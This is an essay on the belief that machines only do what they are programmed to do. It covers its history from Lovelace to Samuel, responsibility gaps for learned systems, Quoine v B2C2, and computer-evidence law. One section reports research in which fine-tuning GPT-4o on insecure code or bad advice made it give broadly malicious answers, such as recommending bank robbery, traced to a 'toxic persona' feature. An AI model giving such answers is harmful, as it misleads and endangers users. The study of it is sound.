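# The belief that a machine only does what it was programmed to do, in liability law and AI oversight

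## The belief, and what learned systems do to it

The belief that a machine does only what its programmers order it to do is older than any working computer. Ada Lovelace published it in 1843, in her notes on a calculating engine that nobody had built, and people have repeated it ever since, both to describe computers and to reassure others about them. In a 2019 judgment, a judge in Singapore wrote that computer programs "do and only do" what people have programmed them to do.

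Lawyers care about the belief because many legal rules depend on what a person knew or wanted. If a program's conduct is really its programmer's conduct, a court can apply those rules to the programmer. Whether that works depends a good deal on the software. In a rule-based program, people wrote the decision rules. A learned system, such as a chatbot, gets its behaviour from numerical values that a training process fits to data or rewards. The developer builds or trains such a system, the deployer puts it to use (often with customers or the public), and the operator runs or supervises it while it works. One company can fill all three roles.

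### Lovelace's sentence and Turing's reply

Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, designed the Analytical Engine in the 1830s as a general-purpose mechanical calculator that would take its instructions from punched cards. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian engineer, described the design in a French memoir of 1842. Lovelace translated the memoir and added seven notes, lettered A to G. She opened Note G by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", followed by the well-known line: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

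Lovelace's line is narrower in context than its reputation suggests. Most of Note G sets out, operation by operation, how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. So from the very beginning, on Lovelace's account, a person had to know the procedure but not the answer. She had already pointed out in Note F that the engine could solve a formula no one had ever worked out, provided someone knew the series of operations. One might even invent mathematical laws arbitrarily and let the engine deduce results from them, though she doubted this would amount to more than "a kind of philosophical amusement".

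Turing (1950) gave the belief the name it still has, "Lady Lovelace's Objection". He thought Lovelace's view was reasonable given the evidence she had. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed a suitable program could make it imitate any digital machine, including one that did think for itself. He answered the variant that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because his hasty calculations of what they would do were wrong. He thought this variant rested on the mistaken assumption that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. He had also set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one.

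That program learned nothing, so a machine can surprise people without learning. At the end of the paper, Turing made a more radical suggestion. He proposed programming something like a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it, partly with reward and punishment signals that make the preceding behaviour more or less likely to recur. He had taught one such machine a few things, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected that the teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still being able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

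He also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules governing the learning stay fixed, and the rules that change during learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind". He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. His account fits the way developers train AI systems today well. People write the training code, which stays fixed during training, and the numbers it produces determine the system's behaviour.

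### The exchange in *Science*

Ten years later, there was a real learning machine to argue about. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) said that the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it should be rejected "in its entirety".

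Wiener's main example was a checkers program from IBM. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then play the move with the highest total. A learning program such as IBM's periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weighting would have corresponded best to winning, and adopts it. After ten to twenty hours of this, the IBM program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people had supplied a fixed list of factors, but the weighting came from the games.

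He allowed that people may, in principle, come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried mostly that they would do so too late. If a factory owner sets a bottle plant to maximise output, for example, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that did not go in. In his view, the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer laid down. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic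 Machinery*, was no less dismissive, describing Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid" and the fears as "largely unjustified".

Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about machines than their tone suggests. Neither thought that the checkers weights came from anywhere except the code, the stored numbers and the games. They disagreed about whether a weighting that Samuel never chose still counts as his intention, and the answer depends heavily on what "subsidiary" means. Samuel intended the program to win, but he did not, in any ordinary sense, intend a particular weight for mobility in its forty-third game. If people intend everything that follows from a procedure they start, then Wiener's factory owner intended his own bankruptcy.

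### Three claims in one sentence

The old sentence packs together at least three claims, and much of the confusion comes from sliding between them.

- The *causal claim* is that every output follows from the machine's code, stored values and input.
- The *specification claim* is that some person wrote down or chose the behaviour in question.
- The *intent claim* is that the behaviour shows what the makers wanted or knew.

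For digital computers, the causal claim is close to a truism, and Samuel was right about it. Hardware faults are an exception, and any random numbers a program draws have to count as input, but neither point gives much support to the idea that the machine acts independently of its program. The mistake is to establish the causal claim and then assume the other two without arguing for them.

The intent claim can fail even without machine learning. A bug in a rule-based program is written behaviour that nobody wanted, so only the specification claim just about holds. In learned systems the specification claim fails too, as a small worked example helps to show.

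### A loan rule and a fitted model

Suppose the credit manager of a small lender writes a rule that approves anyone who earns at least £3,000 a month and has lived at the same address for at least two years. The manager picked both numbers and can defend them.

Now suppose the lender drops the rule and fits a model to six old decisions by its loan officers.

| File | Monthly income (£000) | Years at address | Officer's decision |
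|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | refused |
| B | 2 | 5 | refused |
| C | 3 | 6 | refused |
| D | 3 | 1 | approved |
| E | 4 | 2 | approved |
| F | 4 | 3 | approved |

Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The fitting procedure looks for the weighted sum of income and years that comes closest to those ones and zeros, where "closest" means the smallest total of squared errors. The answer is

score = −0.569 + 0.471 × income − 0.115 × years

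and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The formula reproduces all six decisions.

A new applicant earns £3,000 and has lived at the same address for five years. The manager's rule approves her, but the model scores her at about 0.27 (−0.569 + 1.413 − 0.575) and refuses her. If she had moved in only a year ago, the model would have scored her at 0.73 and approved her, while the manager's rule would have refused her.

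Years at address has a negative weight because, in these six files, the refused applicants had lived at their addresses for four years on average and the approved ones for two. Nobody at the lender believes that a settled address makes a person a worse borrower. File C matters most. Perhaps the officer who refused it knew of a missed payment that neither column records. If that officer had approved the loan, the same arithmetic would have given years at address a weight of *plus* 0.023, and the new applicant would have scored 0.71 and got her loan.

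The causal claim holds fully here, because anyone can recompute the score by hand. The other two claims fail, because no person wrote the 0.115 or the minus sign in front of it, and the refusal is not evidence of anything that anyone at the lender wanted or knew.

People still made many choices. They picked those files and those two columns, and they set the cutoff at 0.5. They had the model copy the officers' past decisions, when they could have had it predict who would repay. They also released it without asking about the minus sign, which was plainly visible. A lender who protests that nobody chose this refusal is right that nobody chose one of the numbers, but leaves out these other decisions.

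In Wiener's checkers machine, too, people supplied the factors and the weights came from the record of games. A manager can read the toy model's three fitted numbers at a glance, but a large language model has billions of them, and hardly any has a meaning as plain as "years at address".

### Insecure code and bank robbery

An experiment reported in 2025 gave vivid evidence of what can go unnoticed at that scale. Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of text and then often fine-tune it, which means a shorter round of further training on narrower examples. Betley and colleagues, in work that later appeared in *Nature*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, and it gave malicious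 or otherwise misaligned answers roughly 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in the original control experiments, which trained on secure code or on insecure code in examples that framed it as educational. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to produce the effect. Something about giving flawed code to a person who had not asked for it seems to have carried over to unrelated subjects.

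Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated wrong answers to questions in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, one model answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a numerical score for each answer and has no bad examples to copy.

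The same team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate directions, and narrowed 2.1 million directions down to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They labelled the strongest a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. After the insecure-code training, 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to undo the damage.

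Work from 2026 mostly supports the persona account but complicates the question of where the personas come from. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocked a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. The result is less conclusive than it looks, because it comes from a single mid-sized model and the block also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the likely origin of such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on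 question-and-answer pairs built from the same content did.

Some of the lower misalignment rates in this literature deserve suspicion. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this kind of research, reports the results of fine-tuning models on data with no malicious content and asking them Betley's eight questions. After training on scatological preferences, 4.5% of coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on another benign dataset, 5.9% did. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on insecure code. Rates that low may show only that fine-tuning on almost anything weakens some of a model's safety training. Rates of 20% or 27.7% are harder to explain that way, though differences in models and grading make exact comparison risky.

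These experiments strengthen the causal claim, because researchers found internal directions that drive the behaviour and could turn it up or down. The specification claim fails for the bank robbery answer, since nobody wrote it, scored it or asked for it. The intent claim fails for that answer too, though a developer who trains on bad car advice may well deserve blame for the car advice. Before 2025 hardly anyone would have expected training on faulty code to make a model malicious on other subjects. A developer who fine-tunes on bad examples now can read about the effect first, so ignorance is a weaker excuse.

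### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for behaviour that nobody wrote or wanted. Matthias developed this idea into an argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and the title became the standard name for the alleged situation in which a learned system causes harm that no person can fairly answer for.

He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, so it is just to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the machine will do. The operator is therefore responsible for normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible when the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns a house down, but the manufacturer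 is responsible if the candle explodes.

Learning breaks this handover. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which leads to a large financial loss. The operator gave no wrong command. Even if the manufacturer could prove that waiting times approach an optimum in the long run, it could not have predicted this wait. Inspection would not have helped, because a neural network contains no list of what it has learned and people can only test it from outside. The manufacturer cannot eliminate errors either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Human supervision is often impossible, because the machine works too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks. Since society will not give up such machines, Matthias concludes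 that there is a growing class of harms over which nobody had enough control to take responsibility.

Much of this is right, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what a person must control to be responsible. In one footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without proper warning of the dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point". In another, he argues that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. For legal purposes, both moves seem the wrong way round. Training, selling and releasing are acts that courts know how to examine in liability cases, and a careful manufacturer ought to act on a known error rate without having to foresee which executive will miss which meeting.

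Later critics go further. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI causes a gap at all, and *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap "a mirage". On the latter view, a system that cannot respond to norms cannot carry any responsibility, so all of it stays with people: designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking the results. This argument needs another step, because an earthquake cannot carry responsibility either, and it does not follow that some human must. People are responsible for what an AI system does because they chose the data, the objective and the moment of release, and could have chosen differently.

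The gap looks most serious in criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) has no legal personality and no intent that a court would recognise, and that its developer cannot predict what it will do. An agent might therefore commit a crime for which no one is responsible. The difficulty grows when several agents interact. Santoni de Sio (2021) divides the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. This distinction helps because an injured person can get compensation from someone who deserves no blame, so legal remedies are easier to find than moral ones. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists legal personhood for AI systems and vicarious responsibility among the proposed legal remedies, but finds no consensus on moral ones.

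### The legal vocabulary

Lawyers had anticipated the difficulty before Matthias named it. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, observed that when software goes wrong, the legal system traces the cause back to a negligent human, whom the victim then sues. He expected this approach to fail for programs that must be unpredictable to be useful, and for results that emerge from many programs interacting across a network. He proposed a registry that would compensate victims without requiring proof of which program or person had caused the harm.

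Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, where the failure causes harm. Foreseeability limits negligence to the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected. Product liability makes manufacturers, and often sellers, legally responsible for defective products. A design defect is a danger in the product's plan and is present in every unit, whereas a manufacturing defect is one unit's departure from the intended design. Much of product liability is strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, although American courts often consider reasonable care in design cases. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, usually an employer for harm that an employee does in the course of the job. The mental element is the knowledge, intention or recklessness that a legal rule requires of the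 defendant. Most serious crimes have one, as do some civil claims, such as fraud.

These rules depend on the old belief to very different degrees. Under strict liability, if the law treated the loan model as a product and her loss as the right kind of harm, the refused borrower would have to prove a defect and a causal link, but not the lender's state of mind. In negligence, she would challenge people's choices, such as why they used those six files and whether anyone looked at the minus sign. A rule with a mental element is more demanding, because someone must have known or intended something, or at least have seen the risk and taken it. Proof that the refusal followed from the code and the stored numbers does not establish any of these mental states.

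## Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

Some legal rules require judges to find a mental state behind a computer's output. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held the insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated.

Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office but did not mention the accident or what time he had received the payment. The computer there automatically issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, about 45 minutes before the accident.

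State Farm refused to pay. Under Kansas law, a party waives a right only by giving it up intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts, and the company blamed the notice on the inexorable processes of a computer. Judge Murrah answered that a computer operates only on the information and directions its human programmers supply, and wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault."

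That is the specification claim, and it mattered less to the decision than its phrasing suggests. State Farm's programmers knew nothing about Bockhorst, but a claims adjuster and his superintendent had the facts four days before the company mailed the notice, and the court treated their knowledge as the company's. The court used the remark about programmers mainly to reject the excuse that nobody could have prevented the notice.

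American judges use much the same picture of machines when writing about people. Calo (2017), in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, searched the legal database Westlaw for "robot" and related words in headnotes, the short summaries of reported cases. Judges had written that a trial judge must not be a robot, that robotic witnesses deserve no trust, and that a person under someone else's robotic control might escape punishment. They nearly always used "robot" to mean a programmable machine that cannot deviate from its instructions. Calo objected that a machine can run on a program and still behave spontaneously.

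Figures of speech are weak evidence of what judges believe about technology, and lawyers, not judges, write the headnotes, as Calo acknowledges. But *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) had already concluded from a wider set of cases that jurists mostly hold poor and increasingly outdated views of robots. Some of those cases concerned real machines. In one, according to the Strauss Center's account of a talk by Calo, judges ruled that the animatronic band at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants did not count as performers for tax purposes.

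### The trades of 19 April 2017

The Singapore dispute relied more heavily on the belief that a machine only does what it was programmed to do, because this time no employee knew the crucial facts when the computers made the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal's account in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) begins with a change of passwords.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that other people had someone to trade with. Its Quoter program set these offers using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges and stopped posting new orders for ether against bitcoin. No error message appeared, because the setting that should have produced one was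 off. Quoine accounted for roughly 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange, so the list of open orders gradually emptied over the next six days.

B2C2, an English trading firm, also made a market there. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed its software almost entirely himself. The program calculated its own price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would stop if the list of orders was empty, so Boonen added a fallback, which he called a "deep price", to ensure the calculation always had a number to start from. For sales of ether, he first set this price very high, then at 50 bitcoin, and finally at 10.

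The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin for one ether. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and a Mr Tomita, were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software continually checked whether their collateral still covered the loans by simulating what it would cost to buy the ether back at the prices then listed. On 19 April almost no sensible offers were left, so the simulation showed a shortfall, and the software automatically bought ether for both customers at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's.

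In 13 trades (the trial judge counted seven), B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the going rate, the ether would have sold for a little over 12 bitcoin. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, put B2C2's receipts at $3.7 million for an outlay of less than $15,000. The exchange's software did not check whether the buyers could pay. It sold some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one buyer, Pulsar, which had only around 13.5.

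Quoine's staff discovered the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, citing a line in the exchange's terms that made a filled order "irreversible".

### Why a mistake needs someone's knowledge

Quoine's main defence was that the trades rested on a unilateral mistake, a mistake by only one side. Courts mostly judge a contract by what people say and do rather than what they privately believe. If a buyer could get out of a sale by swearing that he had misread the price, no seller could rely on a sale. Courts make an exception when the seller knows about the error, since there is little reason to protect someone who never believed that the buyer had agreed.

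Singapore law has two versions of the exception. At common law, the contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. Equity, a separate and more flexible body of rules, lets a court set the contract aside when the other side had only constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable person in its position would have realised the mistake. But equity also requires unconscionable conduct, such as sharp practice.

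A court can fairly easily establish what a buyer knew when the buyer is a person. In an earlier Singapore case, a website offered printers at an obviously wrong price, and the first buyer realised that the offer was too good to be true and told his friends. In Quoine, nobody on either side knew about the trades until they were over.

The mistake must also concern a term of the contract. The judges illustrated this with an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who bought oats. If he merely assumed that the oats were old, he had to take them, even if the farmer noticed his error. He could refuse them only if the farmer knew that he thought the contract required old oats.

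### From the kitchen blender to the programmer

In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Judge Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court found no authority directly on whose knowledge counts when computers make a contract. Quoine asked him to imagine that the parties had met on the floor of an exchange, where presumably nobody would have paid 250 times the going rate. He called this wholly artificial, because everyone had chosen to trade without human intervention. B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the moment of contracting mattered, which would have protected almost anyone who left a computer to trade overnight.

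Thorley rejected both arguments and looked to the programmer. He wrote that the programs were deterministic and had "no mind of their own". Lawrence Akka, a barrister, quotes the reasoning at length in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* (2019). With a blender, the relevant knowledge belongs to the cook who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. But the person who switches on trading software may not know how it sets prices. A court should therefore ask what the person "responsible for causing it to work in the way it did" knew when writing the relevant part of the program.

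That person was Boonen, who Thorley found knew that the order list might empty and that his deep price would then go out to the exchange. Boonen thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not worked out how one might happen. He realised that someone's error, possibly his own, could be the cause, but did not believe it was the only possible one. He mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Thorley found this part of the case the most troubling, but concluded that Boonen had been opportunistic but not sinister and had not known of any mistake.

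The specification claim was true on these facts, since Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself. The intent claim was only half true, because he meant the program to make that offer but hardly expected anyone to accept it.

Commentators quickly objected to the timing. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik thought it unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of a future mistake, "a la Nostradamus". They also warned that a rule requiring knowledge of a particular deal would make algorithmic traders immune, because they never have that knowledge in advance. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer had suggested that the programmer's state of mind might carry forward for as long as the code stayed the same. Yeo acted for B2C2, according to his chambers, Fountain Court.

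Four of the five appeal judges kept Thorley's rule but changed it in two ways. They agreed that programmers "are not expected to be prophets", so it is enough to know of the *type* of mistake that later occurs. They also extended the period in which knowledge counts, so that it runs from the programming up to the contract and includes what "the person running the algorithm" learns in that time. Someone who discovers that a program is profiting from other people's errors, and leaves it running for that reason, can no longer rely on having been innocent when the code was written.

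The majority then asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of this. They answered no to both, reasoning that he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" that began with Quoine's passwords.

The words "only ever" make the programmer's knowledge very hard to prove. He lacks that knowledge if he can honestly imagine even one reason other than mistake for someone to pay his price, however far-fetched. Boonen's reason was an unfathomable market event, though no such event had ever happened.

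The majority also held, unlike Thorley, that the buyers had made no mistake about a term, because both programs had arrived at the price exactly as designed. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down. The majority more or less said that the lack of a mistake about a term was enough to defeat the common-law defence. They went on to consider Boonen's knowledge partly because they had left open whether equity is stricter or looser about the kind of mistake required. A later court therefore has some room to treat the programmer rule as less than settled.

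### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed that Quoine had no remedy at common law. But he thought a court applying equity should ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The contract should be voidable, in his view, if that trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

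Mance had unusually good evidence in an email that Boonen sent Quoine at 6.15 on the morning after the trades, under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Thorley's judgment did not mention the email. The majority gave it little weight because it showed only what Boonen thought after the contracts existed. They added that, if anything, a man who had set a trap would not have reacted like that. Mance thought the timing hardly mattered, because B2C2 recognised the error as soon as a human being looked and still insisted on keeping the money.

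The majority had called the imaginary trading floor artificial, and Mance said the same of Thorley's approach. In an ordinary case of mistake, a court first looks at the market on the day, but Thorley's approach left that out and asked what Boonen had believed while writing code. Mance also pointed out that such breakdowns need not be anyone's fault, since a mouse, for example, might have eaten through the cable to the Quoter.

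The best argument against Mance is that traders need certainty. The parties had agreed to trade at machine speed and had not bargained for a chance to review the results, and the majority saw no principled basis for giving them one afterwards. Trades can also quickly become hard to undo. Before Quoine reversed these, B2C2's software had already sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance answered that equity can refuse relief where innocent third parties would suffer, and nobody had claimed that here. That seems right for a price 250 times too high, but it gives much less guidance for a price 15% too high, where reasonable traders might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

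### Deterministic but not predictable

Thorley confined his rule to deterministic programs and expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own". The majority used the same limit. The precaution is sensible, but the word "deterministic" doesn't separate programs the way the judges seem to have wanted.

The Court of Appeal defined a deterministic algorithm as one that always produces the same output from the same input. It then added, as if restating the definition, that such a program does just what its programmer told it to do and cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions. These are different properties. The fitted loan model in the previous section is deterministic by the court's definition, since it always returns the same score for the same applicant, but it learned its weights and nobody wrote them. The same is true of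 a large neural network if its weights stay fixed and it uses no random numbers.

Randomness makes the line look even stranger. Suppose Boonen had added a tiny random variation to every quote, so that identical conditions produced slightly different prices. His program would no longer have been deterministic, unless the random draw counts as part of the input, but he would have known just as much about it as before.

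Predictability is a separate matter because it depends on what a person can work out in advance. Turing's Manchester program was deterministic and still hard to predict. A programmer may know every rule without having traced all the consequences, or may know the consequences for each input but not which inputs will arrive. Boonen had both problems, and his program was also trading against other people's software, which reacted to an order list that all the programs were changing. Although he had written the program and chosen the price, when he first saw the trades he thought, "Wow, there must have been something incredible happened in the market overnight."

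Determinism supports the causal claim and allows an expert to replay the night of 19 April and explain every trade afterwards. But it is poor evidence of what anyone expected beforehand, which is what matters in the law of mistake.

### The rule applied to a trading system that learns

Suppose B2C2 had replaced Boonen's rules with a system that learned to set prices from trading records, with profit as its reward. An ordinary offer at 1% above the market earns 0.0004 bitcoin per ether. An offer at 10 bitcoin earns 9.96 when somebody accepts it, so even if the ordinary offer always finds a buyer, the 10-bitcoin offer is more profitable on average if more than about one in 24,900 is accepted. A few nights like 19 April in the training records might be enough to teach the system to quote 10 bitcoin whenever the order list runs thin. Nearly all the buyers would be people whose own software had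 failed, so the system would be making money from mistakes although nobody had planned it.

It is hard to say who the programmer is. One engineer wrote the training code, someone else may have chosen profit as the reward, a third person collected the records, and a trader decided to switch the system on. Each of them partly fits Thorley's description of the person responsible for causing the software to work as it did. Tom Whittaker, a solicitor, raised the same difficulty in SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020). He noted that machine learning can involve several programmers, long development and contributions from users, and that even a system's builders may be unable to explain a particular decision.

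Thorley's date does not fit either. He looked to the time when the programmer wrote the relevant part of the program, but here that part is a set of numbers produced by training, which may be repeated every night. When the engineer wrote the training code, the offer of 10 bitcoin did not yet exist in any form. The majority's longer period works much better because it covers test results, trading logs and complaints from other traders.

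Someone who is unaware of an offer can't know that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so at common law B2C2 would win more easily than it did with Boonen's program. But a developer would be much worse placed than Boonen if she ran the system on old data, saw that most of the profit came from a handful of nights at wild prices, and released it anyway. A developer who ran no such test might be better placed than either of them, so the rule could perversely encourage developers not to test.

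Equity could correct this, since constructive knowledge covers what a reasonable developer would have found out. But equity also requires unconscionable conduct, and the Court of Appeal had said in the printer case that this depends on what a party actually knew. The majority in Quoine noticed the tension between the two requirements and left it unresolved. As things stand, a merely careless developer would probably keep the windfall.

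Mance's test gives the same answer for the learned system as for Boonen's, because it doesn't require anyone to look inside the program, an advantage Whittaker also noticed. The test would work less well for a subtler system that learned to make 3% from other people's small errors thousands of times a day, because no single trade would make a reasonable trader suspect a breakdown.

### Alternatives to the programmer

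Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, accepts the result in Quoine but thinks the courts considered too few people's knowledge. A programmer often works to a client's instructions, much as a lawyer drafts a contract, and no court would interpret a contract by considering only the lawyer. The problem is worse with off-the-shelf software, because its author may never have heard of the exchange, while the firm that bought it may have chosen it because it profits from other people's errors. Boonen was both the programmer and a director of B2C2, so the distinction made little difference in his case. The criticism is a little harsh on the appeal majority, who did include the person running the algorithm, but they did not discuss why a firm chooses one program over another.

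Dhanoa would borrow from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under the Restatement, a party can escape a contract it based on a seriously mistaken basic assumption if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. This does not apply if the mistaken party had taken on the risk of the mistake, for example by agreement. The unconscionability ground does not depend on what anyone knew, so it is easier to apply to a learned system. It would not necessarily have helped Quoine, because a court might well find that people who use automated trading take on the risk of breakdowns.

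At trial, Quoine had proposed an alternative, arguing that the law should treat trading algorithms as the legal agents of the people who use them. It relied on Scholz's article *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) and an earlier one by Samir Chopra and Laurence White. An agent acts for another person, the principal, and can bind the principal to contracts within the agent's authority. This is attractive for learned systems because the principal need not foresee each deal. The agent's authority also has limits, so a court might hold that no trader had authorised software to pay 250 times the market price.

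The law often treats what a human agent knows as known to the principal, but Boonen's program had no knowledge to attribute to B2C2. Quoine therefore relied on what the programmer would have known and intended. Thorley rejected the agency theory but agreed that the programmer's state of mind was relevant, and he decided against Quoine on that basis.

The contracts' existence could be explained without agency. The appeal majority relied on an English decision about insurance software and an older one about a car park's ticket machine. On this reasoning, someone who sets up a machine to make deals accepts in advance the deals it makes, even without knowing about each one. The reasoning applies equally to a learned system, because it depends on a person's choice to use the machine. The judges had to consider a state of mind only because of the law of mistake.

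Giancaspro (2022), in *I, Contract*, concludes that the law of mistake will usually give no relief when a machine makes a purchase its owner dislikes. He imagines a coffee machine that can order its own supplies and buys extra pods for the winter, or switches flavours because its owner might like some variety. The owner may be annoyed, but the machine has worked within its programmed limits, so Giancaspro calls this an unwelcome decision rather than an error. He advises settling in the contract who bears the risk.

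Lord Hodge, then deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, doubted in a 2020 lecture that equity could develop to accommodate autonomous computer trading. "Legislation will probably be needed", he said, as the Law Gazette reported. The Singapore majority thought that judges could adapt the existing law for now, though they accepted that legislators might eventually have to step in.

Quoine had tried something like Giancaspro's solution. Four weeks before the trades, it posted risk warnings on its website, including a statement that it might cancel any transaction made at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that the statement never became part of the contract because Quoine had not properly told users that the terms had changed.

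## The Post Office prosecutions and the presumption that computers work

In *Quoine*, nobody disputed what the programs had done. Far more often, a computer's output is used as evidence, and the parties argue about whether it is true. For about fifteen years from 1999, the Post Office, the state-owned company behind Britain's network of post office branches, used figures from an accounting system called Horizon to prosecute the people who ran those branches. Programmers at Fujitsu and the company it had absorbed wrote Horizon's rules, and the system did not learn from data. For nearly all of that time, English law presumed that it worked.

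### Section 69 and its repeal

Before 2000 the law was stricter on paper. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that there was no reason to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, called this a "vital protection" in the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The requirement was fairly easy to meet in practice. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills because she knew how they normally worked.

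The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended abolishing section 69 in 1997, concluding that it "serves no useful purpose", as quoted in the Law Gazette. It reasoned that most computer error is either obvious at once or comes from the data somebody entered, so proof that the machine was working would not catch the errors that mattered. It also thought that computers were becoming too complicated for anyone to certify. The Post Office had told the Commission in 1995 that it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed that computer evidence was accurate, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

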